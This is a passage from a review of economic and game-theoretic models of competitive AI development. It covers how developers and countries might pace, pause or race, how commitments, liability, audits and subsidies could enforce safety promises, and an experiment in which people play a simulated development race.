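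The value of the slowdown depends on what the follower does next. If the follower keeps racing and the leader then resumes racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. But if both firms pace once they are level, the model's formulas give the leader 0.370. The middle region is therefore an assurance game. With these payoffs, the leader should slow down if it sees more than a 17% chance that the follower will join in. The threshold is low because the slowdown is short and the leader loses little if it fails.

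Firms that remember past behaviour can also sustain the better outcome if each paces for as long as both have always paced, and races forever after either departs. This threat works only if the firms would carry it out. Fudenberg and Koh show that they would, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because once a race has restarted, each firm's best response to the other is to race. If a departure is visible at once, the firm that departs gets 0.3448 instead of 0.4.

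However, firms can cooperate and still expose everyone to the hazard. When the discount rate and the hazard together are less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns pushing ahead of the threshold, and both do better than they would by pacing.

### Restraint that rivals cannot see

A developer's internal models are usually stronger than the ones it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. The rival then races too but never closes the gap.

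This result needs a hazard with a ceiling, so suppose the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as the frontier passes the threshold and stays there. The effective hazard is still 0.9 and pacing is still worth 0.4. Racing in secret is worth 0.3448 if the lag is zero, and more as the lag grows. It reaches 0.4 at a lag of about 0.61, which is L\*, the longest lag at which pacing can survive. By then the cheater's lead makes its profits 36% higher than they would be in an even race. At a hazard of 0.6, L\* is only about 0.09, because racing was nearly as good as pacing to begin with. (These are not months. If firms discounted the future at 10% a year, one unit of time would be 30 years, so only the comparison between the two lags means anything.)

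Anything that reveals internal progress sooner, such as placing independent evaluators inside the company, shortens the lag and makes pacing easier to sustain. The assumption that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until deployment is doubtful, because developers use their newest models internally first. A hidden model could therefore add to the hazard and speed up research before any rival knows about it.

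*Racing to Ruin* changes two features of this set-up. A firm that stops can never start again, and only developing the technology creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though competition delays this. In one example, firms that split the prize evenly regardless of progress stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 per unit of time. If the more capable firm gets a larger share, they can continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

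If news of a stop travels too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When one firm stops first, its rival keeps advancing, and the firm that stopped remains exposed to the danger, until the rival finds out. Doubts about the rival can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh model this by having each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or never.

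Faster detection can make restraint harder, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only still faster detection restores it. A partial improvement in monitoring could leave an industry worse off than either secrecy or near-complete openness would.

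### When a slowdown brings nothing in return

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, models a race in which rivals can't restrain each other at all. The race ends when one player deploys, and a player about to deploy compares going first only with going second. Suppose a player spends 1 to deploy, and deployment is safe half the time. If it is safe, the player that deployed gets the whole prize. Otherwise, each player loses 10. With a prize of 8, the expected value is −2 for going first and −5 for going second, so a player deploys even though it expects a loss. It would deploy for any prize above 2, but would expect a gain only if the prize were above 12. A worse disaster would raise only the threshold of 12.

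The comparison leaves out the option of nobody deploying, which is worth zero to both. It describes the last days of a winner-take-all race reasonably well, but it poorly describes the earlier years, when a developer can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again.

The paper's conclusions about monitoring follow from the same premise. A leader that learns from inspections that its rival is far from being able to deploy can be careful, but a trailing developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system because it expects to lose everything otherwise. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, there is never a point after which being ahead decides the outcome, and seeing a rival's progress sooner always helps to sustain pacing.

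*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes both situations in one model. A population of simulated developers races in pairs over W steps for a prize B, earning a small income at each step. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others reciprocate, starting safe and then copying their rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate more successful ones, so when two types compete, the type that does better against an even mix of both tends to spread.

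In a short race where the prize is worth 100 per step, s is 1.5 and the risk of a setback is 60%, two safe developers get 50 each per step and two unsafe ones get 30 each, leaving out the small income. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 60, and the safe one gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe behaviour spreads although everyone would do better if all were safe. At a risk of 70%, an unsafe developer gets only 45 against a safe one, which makes this an assurance game. Unsafe behaviour still spreads, because against an even mix of safe and unsafe developers it earns about 34 on average, while safe behaviour earns 25. Safe behaviour takes over only when the risk is above 78% (in general, 1 − 1/(3s)), although it is better for the group from 33% (1 − 1/s).

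Reciprocity doesn't lower that 78%, because a reciprocating developer starts with a safe step. By the time it copies its rival and rushes, the rival is already far enough ahead to win the prize.

In a long race of a million steps, the prize hardly matters and developers compete for the income from each step. A reciprocator loses a little in the first step and matches its rival in all the rest. If unsafe work has a 10% chance of detection at each step, the payoffs imply that consistently safe developers outcompete unsafe ones when the risk of a setback is above 56%, while reciprocators do so above 25%. The 25% figure is too low, because in Han and colleagues' payoff table a reciprocator that has switched to unsafe work no longer risks a setback. Including that risk raises the figure to about 49%, which is also the point at which safety becomes better for the group. Reciprocity would then still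 favour safe work in a long race when safety is better for the group, but not at the lower risks where Han and colleagues report too much caution and suggest encouraging risk-taking. Their suggestion is also based only on the developers' welfare, not the public's.

Reciprocity can restrain developers only if enough of the race remains for a rival's response to matter. If developers come to believe that the next model will settle the competition, they may stop cooperating even if the danger and their trust in each other have not changed.

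### How long a leader can wait

A leader that pauses while its rival continues has a limited time before the rival passes it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates this time for two countries. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the learning closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. Once the leader halts, the follower slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to learn. It catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u is the ratio of its progress from learning to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If u is 3.9 and δ is about 13%, a follower that was six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up.

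Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the 12 months are an input to the model rather than a result. Under the model, these numbers imply that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would do so in 4.4 months. How long a real developer could pause therefore depends on how much its rivals learn from it, which outsiders can't easily measure.

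A leader protects its lead better by slowing down than by halting. In this calibration, it stays ahead indefinitely if it devotes at least 0.86% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it devotes only 0.5% to capability research and a quarter to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

A mutual pause avoids that limit because the gap stays fixed, but computing power keeps growing while both sides wait, so a country that starts cheating later in the pause catches up faster. In Gan's game, which includes this effect, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating without a timely response, 1 from an open race, and 0.6 from waiting while the other side cheats. A cheater caught in time gets only 1, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. The less time there is to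 catch a cheater, the more monitoring this takes, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Detections per month needed to deter cheating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

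The countries will pay for at most 0.056 detections per month, a limit they reach at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. These dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, but the mechanism behind them doesn't depend on those choices. A visible lead can stay the same while the time to respond to cheating shrinks.

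The estimated benefits of pausing depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish the race somehow ends the danger from the other's AI as well. Under that assumption, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, almost as far as a mutual pause of the same length (27%), and a 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 7%. Without the assumption, the chance is 99% in a race, 94% after the leader's pause and 79% after the 24-month mutual pause.

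More danger doesn't always make an agreement easier to keep. The payoffs in the game assume lower risks than the scenario does. With the scenario's own risks, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but restraint is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

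### More rivals, different fears and uncontrolled safety progress

Most of these results are for two players. Fudenberg and Koh can extend one of them to any number of firms if every stop is immediately visible. The last active firm will want to stop, the second-to-last can foresee this, and so on back to the first. Without such visibility, more players make restraint harder. Han and colleagues find that with more teams, unsafe behaviour spreads against the group's interest over a wider range of risks, because one unsafe team is enough to win the prize. It also becomes harder to be confident that every rival will hold back. In the assurance game with a shared cost of 3, a developer had to be two-thirds sure that its one rival would do so. With four rivals, any one of which could spoil the outcome, being 90% sure of each gives only a 66% chance that all four will hold back.

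Whether similar rivals find restraint easier depends on why they hold back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader has to let the follower draw level before both can pace, and a smaller lead is easier to give up. In the paper's example, a leader ahead by more than about 0.29, a gap at which it earns roughly 2.4 times its rival's profits, would do better to race forever than to start waiting at once. In Gan's game, both sides keep their positions and a lead buys time to respond to cheating, so near equals need more monitoring and their agreement ends sooner. A leader would prefer a pact that froze the current ranking to one that let rivals catch up, but the rivals may not agree to a freeze.

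Like the work of Abraham and colleagues, these models mostly assume that rivals agree on how dangerous the technology is. In the example, a firm that estimated the effective hazard at 0.4 instead of 0.9 would race even against a rival certain to pace. Better monitoring of each other's AI models would not help, because the firms disagree about the danger rather than about each other's actions.

Disagreement over which developer is more careful can be worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds a "saviour premium" to the value of going first, equal to the loss from a disaster multiplied by how much more confident a player is in its own safety than in its rival's. In the earlier example, a player that puts its own chance of safe deployment at 50% and its rival's at 45% gains a premium of 0.5, and the smallest prize for which it would deploy falls from 2 to 1. If the loss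 from a disaster were 20 instead of 10, it would deploy for no prize. Both players can believe they are the safer one, and the players who fear a disaster most then have the strongest reason to deploy first.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety improves at the rate g whatever the firms do. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper cutoff to 0.8 and end the racing equilibrium. But a firm that funded this progress would also protect its rival, so each firm has a reason to let the other fund it. Gan's agreement addresses this problem by binding both countries to the same safety research. In the illustrative game, this extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

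Slowing down could also slow safety research, for instance if researchers need the most capable models to study how such models fail. If g fell below 0.1 in the same example, the lower cutoff would rise above 0.9 and only racing would remain. No one can measure the threshold directly, either. Two developers that both sincerely intend to keep pace with safety may disagree about how high it is, and each could then mistake the other's honest judgment for the start of a race.

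## Designs meant to make safety promises hold

A developer that cannot count on its rivals' restraint can still try to bind itself, or a government can bind it. Whether the promise then holds depends on one comparison. A developer keeps a promise when

G ≤ pF + V

where G is the gain from breaking the promise, p is the chance that somebody detects the breach, F is the penalty after detection, and V is the future value the developer can expect to lose because others stop trusting it.

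The developer that promised to pause its next model if the safeguards were not ready would lose 5 by pausing, so G is 5. Suppose outsiders would detect a breach half the time, and a regulator would then impose a penalty of 4. Detection would also end the public's trust, which is worth 0.4 a year to the developer through easier hiring and friendlier lawmakers. At a discount rate of 20% a year, that trust is worth 2 today, and the developer would lose it half the time, so V is 1. The right side is then 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. The developer would gain 5 by breaking the promise and expects to lose 3, so it breaks the promise.

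Each design below could close the gap by changing one part of the comparison.

| Design | What it changes | What the example requires |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise backed by reputation | The value of trust, and so V | 6 instead of 2 |
| Conditional commitment | G | 3 instead of 5 |
| Fine or liability | F | 8 instead of 4 |
| Independent audit | p, and V with it | 83% instead of 50% |
| Subsidy for keeping the promise | G | A payment of 2 |

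A promiser can also make a promise impossible to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, calls this a foreclosure guarantee and contrasts it with costly signals, which leave the promiser able to break the promise. A developer might do something similar by giving an outside body a veto over releases.

### Reputation and claims that outsiders can check

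A promise on a company's website carries no fine for breaking it, so it works only through V, the value of trust. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes in a short review of commitment devices that reputation depends on accurate monitoring and patient players. In the example, trust is worth 8 at a discount rate of 5%, and the developer keeps its promise. At 40%, trust is worth only 1. A developer that expects the race to be over in two years will behave like the one with the 40% rate, because it has little time left to suffer from losing trust.

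Competition can also weaken the effect of reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic models in which a firm's reputation makes up for what customers can't see about a product's safety. The effect shrinks as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike.

Outsiders can't catch a company breaking a promise as vague as "develop AI responsibly". In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. Their suggestions included outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, records of how a system was built, and detailed measurement of the computing power used in a single project. Such measurement would help outsiders check a company's promise to devote a fifth of its computing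 power to safety, but it wouldn't show whether the company had relabelled other work as safety work.

Progress has been slow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside assessors mostly measure what models do and rarely confirm specific claims, partly because companies' claims are still too vague to confirm.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment lowers G, because the developer loses less by pausing when its rivals pause too. But the promise lapses if even one rival continues, which is when the pressure to cut safety is greatest. The condition also gives the developer a reason to interpret its rivals' behaviour uncharitably.

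Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added sanctions to this idea in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using the short race from *To regulate or not*. Two developers can pledge to work safely, and the pledge binds only if both make it. A sanction slows down a developer that pledges and then cuts safety, but it does not apply to one that openly refuses to pledge.

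Refusing to pledge still leaves a developer worse off, because developers that make the conditional pledge work safely with others that pledge and unsafely with those that refuse. At a 60% risk of a setback, a developer that refuses therefore gets a payoff of about 30 per step, compared with about 50 if it had signed and worked safely.

A developer can still sign a pledge and then cheat. In one version of the model, the sanction cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and imposing it slows the honest developer from 1 to 0.7. The honest developer soon overtakes and wins. But if imposing the sanction stops the honest developer completely, the cheat wins anyway. In the simulations, developers that pledged and punished became the most common type at moderate risks, though some cheats survived when punishment greatly slowed the punisher. An outside institution can avoid this problem because it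 isn't in the race.

Another kind of promise makes winning less attractive. Under the Windfall Clause, which Brundage and colleagues mention, companies would commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. If most developers did this, each would benefit somewhat from the others' success, so G would fall for all of them.

### Penalties that a developer may be unable to pay

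Doubling the fine from 4 to 8 makes the example promise hold if p stays at 50%, but the larger fine may cause p to fall. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties", a known result about games between an inspector and a potential violator. Because inspections are expensive, the inspector carries out just enough of them to leave the violator indifferent between complying and cheating. That takes a 50% chance of inspection if a caught developer loses 10 in total, but only 25% if it loses 20. The larger penalty saves the inspector money, but the violator cheats as often as before. A government can avoid this by fixing the inspection rate in advance.

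Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, but no company can pay more than it has. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when its assets would not cover the damages. Suppose a developer with $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $200 billion of damage. Halving that chance would reduce the expected damage by $1 billion but the developer's own expected losses by only $100 million. The developer would turn down a $500 million precaution that halved the chance, even though the precaution would prevent twice that much expected damage.

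Compulsory insurance could help by making developers pay for risk before any disaster happens. Insurers would base premiums on the expected loss and charge less to developers that take more care. Governments would have to require the insurance, because a company has no reason to insure against damages it could not afford to pay. Insurance also creates moral hazard, where the insured take less care because someone else will pay. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance makes an industry safer only where inspections, deductibles and conditions on coverage outweigh this effect.

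Trout also tested whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Based on their mid-2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed investors to put in more money. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since. Trout concluded, to his surprise, that companies' inability to pay damages was not the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He thought the race for market share was at least as important a problem.

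He therefore favours requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only against catastrophes. A specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, would provide the cover, and they could not insure themselves through a subsidiary.

None of this covers a disaster far above $20 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer can't. Such a rule would do little to change the reckless company's incentives, but it would give its rivals a reason to watch it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes larger punitive damages for near misses, so that a developer pays for the risk of catastrophe while it still has money. Others want to limit punitive damages because such damages make liability harder to insure.

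### Auditors and the people who pay them

If audits raise the chance of detection, p, to 83%, the example promise holds without a larger fine. But p is the chance that an auditor finds a breach multiplied by the chance that it then reports it. An auditor that finds 90% of breaches and reports half of those gives a p of 45%, which is lower than the 50% in the example.

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues left open whether developers, taxpayers or someone else should pay for audits. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues warned that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may become rubber stamps, and said this had happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. AI assessors also have a reason to be lenient because developers take part voluntarily and could refuse them access to the next model.

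Insurers could pay auditors instead, since insurers lose money if an auditor understates a risk. A regulator could pay auditors from a common pool, or an industry body could fund them through a levy. Evidence on these alternatives is scarce, although an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who paid the auditors of polluting plants. Brundage and colleagues recommend more research before anyone settles on a payment model.

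An AI auditor's independence depends on the model it is built on as well as on who pays it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors from self-review up to an auditor that another party appoints and pays. It treats shared models as a separate problem, because an auditor built on the same model as the system it checks is likely to have the same blind spots. If each misses 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when their misses are independent, and 5.5% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

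Someone also has to check the auditors. In the *Audit the Auditors* (2026) model, an auditor works harder when the party relying on the audit commits in advance to more checking. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Even good auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception by the developer. That would require the highest of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define, and the top two are not yet feasible.

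### Subsidies and cheaper computing power

A government could offer the developer a payment of 2 to keep its promise to pause. This works because the developer gets the payment only if it pauses. Money or computing power that the developer gets either way gives it no added reason to pause, and the developer can use it to go faster.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. A parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

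If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, the turning point is θ = 1. When a developer quadruples its computing power and keeps the same split between safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 41% if θ = 0.5 but fall by about 29% if θ = 1.5. In the second case, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous, and taxing it would make the race safer. Nobody knows whether θ is above or below 1 for AI development.

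A large enough subsidy to a single developer can lower the risk as far as the government likes. Rivals fall too far behind to compete, so the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This assumes that better performance doesn't also increase the prize. A small subsidy can do harm, because the race stays close and rivals cut safety to keep up.

Helping the more careful developer can backfire for the same reason. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the careful developer when it believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. When their beliefs differ only modestly, subsidising the careless developer may be safer. The careless developer then feels less pressure to cut corners, and its careful rival gives up less safety to compete. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them. They suggest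 studying contracts that give a developer cheaper computing power in return for a promised level of safety.

### Promising before anyone knows how productive safety research is

Penalties can't make a developer keep a promise that is impossible to keep. Proposals for pacing usually include promises to limit both the danger and the delay, the latter so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. Whether anyone can do both depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what a regulator can guarantee if it has to write the rules before knowing how much protection the research provides.

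The numbers come from the same AI Futures Project scenario that Gan's other models use. The regulator caps the three companies' combined hazard at 0.049 a month, or about 0.016 each. It also limits the delay in reaching any level of capability to 12 months, so the 18-month takeoff period can stretch to at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it about 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety and research is as productive as the scenario assumes, this takes 17.2 months. At 57% of that productivity, it takes the full 30 months and leaves no computing power for building the model. Below 57%, no rule makes it possible to keep both promises.

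One policy is sure to work at 69% or above. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and keep using the rest for safety. At 69%, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months, which Gan values at 13% of five years of service. Between 57% and 69%, the answer is unknown.

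Better evidence about safety research would reduce how much value customers lose under the guarantee. If the regulator could rule out that the research is less productive than assumed, 7.5 months of it at the start would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but still about half of the value in the first two. If half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to the final ones, however, doing safety research first fails to secure the guarantee even at the assumed productivity.

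A regulator can also fix how developers divide their computing power, which makes the schedule certain but not the risk. In one such rule, capability research gets 7.7% and safety research 25%, and development takes 30 months however well the safety research goes. If that research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. A ceiling on hazard limits the risk, but the delay then depends on how productive safety research is. If it is half as productive as assumed, staying under the ceiling takes 25 months of delay instead of 12.

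Developers could stay under the ceiling every month and still run a high total risk. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The policies above do much better only because their hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. Gan assumes that developers comply and that assessors can measure the hazard, so the results show which promises are possible but not which ones developers would keep.

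### Rules that reward silence or move effort elsewhere

Some safety policies, such as Anthropic's capability thresholds, require costly safeguards only after the developer declares a model dangerous. If the safeguards cost 5, the developer loses 5 by declaring this. It can avoid that loss by running a weaker test or interpreting unclear results in its own favor. Neither visibly breaks a promise, so p is close to zero.

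A warning can also help rivals by revealing how far the developer has progressed. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), this hurts leading laboratories the most, so they withhold verifiable findings more often, which would make warnings rarest where the models are most advanced. Reporting privately to a government partly avoids this problem, but *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that developers feared leaks of trade secrets, employees lacked whistleblower protection, and the government had no clear office to receive the reports.

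One remedy is to penalize developers for withholding findings. *Damages and Materiality* (2024), a model of what companies tell investors, finds that higher damages for withholding information can move firms from disclosing sparingly to disclosing fully. If outsiders would uncover a hidden finding one time in five, the developer in the example would have to lose at least 25 when caught for the penalty to deter hiding. But a developer that never runs the test has no finding to hide, so the penalty could discourage testing. It may be better to trigger the safeguards by something the developer doesn't declare, such as an outside assessor's test or the amount of computing power used in training.

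Measurable triggers can lead developers to neglect risks that the rule doesn't measure. Suppose a company has 100 testers, and the number of flaws they find in an area equals the square root of the number of testers working on it. With 50 testers on biological weapons and 50 on deception, they find about 7 flaws in each area. If a rule counts only biological weapons flaws and the company moves everyone to that area, they find 10 flaws there and none in deception. The measured count rises from about 7 to 10, but the total falls from about 14 to 10.

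A measure can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues give the example of early rules that applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power in pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of training. Developers have since relied more on later training and on computing power used while a model answers, so that threshold captures less of what makes a model capable.

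Safety effort can also shift between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general model and another that adapts it. A minimum safety level for the second company can lead the first to put less effort into safety, because it knows the second will have to make up part of the difference. Total safety can fall, but only if the minimum is below what the companies would have reached without regulation. Tsoy found no such effect in a model with several competing customers and a different cost of safety, so the effect may depend on how the market works.

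### The objection that early rules slow useful work

In Han and colleagues' model, sanctions on all unsafe work make developers too cautious when the risk of a setback is low enough that the group does better by going fast. A regulator can't easily tell whether the risk is that low, because data on a new technology arrive late. Rules can also favour large companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon products because they couldn't manage even a basic audit.

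Han and colleagues reply that sanctions should apply only to developers that have pledged. When risk is low, developers can avoid sanctions by declining to pledge, so the regulator doesn't need to know the risk in advance. This works well when a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, as in their model, but poorly when a catastrophe would hurt others too, because a developer that refuses to pledge may cause it.

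Another response is to make rules narrower and easier to adjust. Brundage and colleagues would direct audits at companies within about a year of the state of the art, let expert regulators grant quick exemptions, and make thresholds easy to change. Trout argues that insurance premiums can adjust as evidence comes in, without a new law each time. Both proposals still require someone to judge the risk early, and both will sometimes burden a harmless product or miss a dangerous one. Waiting for better evidence is also risky because, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, it may be too late to control a technology by the time its effects are clear.

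## Experiments in which people and language models play a development race

Formal models make assumptions about how a developer will respond to a rival. Experiments can test whether people respond that way, at least in a game. The most direct attempt so far is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. It puts human players into a race similar to the simulated ones in the earlier work Han led on reciprocity and safety pledges.

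### A race for two pounds

The researchers recruited players online and paired them to race, each running a company that competed for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Players also earned points each round, listed here with the player's own points first and the rival's second.

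| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. Races ran for nine rounds on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied.

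Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a "setback", which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time carried half that risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a loser kept its round earnings however often it had chosen Unsafe.

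Here is how a short race might go with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | Total steps (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 1, 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 2.5, 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6 |

If the race ends there, A has 108.4 points and a 36% risk of losing them, for an expected 69.4. B keeps 6.6. If A had chosen Safe in round 5, the two would have tied, and A would have had 57 points and a 24% risk, for an expected 43.3. The half step added far more to A's expected points than the extra risk took away. It would have been worth taking even with a maximum risk of 90%.

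This makes safety fragile in the game. If players had to make one choice for the whole race, a maximum risk of 60% or 90% would create an assurance game. Against an always-Safe rival, a player who is always Safe averages 59 points, while one who is always Unsafe averages 48.6 at a 60% maximum and 12.2 at 90%. But players choose each round, and a player who is Unsafe once and Safe afterward beats an always-Safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, that player can expect about 103 points and runs a risk of less than 7%.

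### What the players did

Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a person's taste for risk to predict Unsafe choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but this pick did not predict their choices in the race.

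After seeing how the first groups behaved, Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum. Those players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups was just large enough to be statistically significant. The result is hard to interpret, though. This later group was 69% South African, compared with 23% for the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics. A 10% maximum is also below the level, about 13%, at which safety becomes better for the pair, so choosing Unsafe in that group was not a failure to cooperate.

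The findings in the paper's title and conclusions come from an exploratory analysis, in which Domingos and Han looked for patterns after the registered predictions failed. They used 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on the rival's last move was about 0.61, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8. For a player who had just played Safe and was about level with the rival, that would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. The regression that Domingos and Han had planned in advance gives a smaller coefficient, 0.28, which just misses statistical significance and would raise the chance only to 57%. That regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of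 the apparent copying probably reflects differences between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each extra step of lead multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 0.74, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. When the regression left out the player's first move, the p-value rose to 0.11. The estimate also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The results are also hard to interpret because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to rush anyway.

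People who started with Unsafe also had about 1.2 times the odds of choosing it later, though this estimate was not statistically significant in the fullest regression.

These results don't isolate the effect of competition, because every participant had a rival, and the prize and the speed advantage of Unsafe work were the same in all three groups. A group that raced against the clock, or for a prize of 10 points, would have shown how much of the Unsafe play came from the rivalry. The experiment does suggest that people in a race pay more attention to each other than to the size of the risk, which fits the models in which developers reciprocate.

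### A risk that losers escape

A setback in this game wipes out only that player's own earnings, whereas the disasters in most of the formal models hit everyone. This difference can make losing on purpose a good strategy. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90% and a rival who always rushes, a player who also always rushes ties and expects 6.8 points. A player who starts Safe and then rushes finishes half a step behind, never faces the setback and keeps 16.6 points, more than the 11.8 the winner expects. If the winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings, the trailing player would expect only about 1.7.

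It is unclear whether a shared risk would make real players more or less cautious. Losing the race would no longer protect them from the danger, so they would have a reason to keep the whole race safe. But the hazard externality, which the experiment leaves out, would make them less cautious. Adding a group in which one player's setback ruined both would be simple, and would test the part of the theory that matters most for catastrophic risk.

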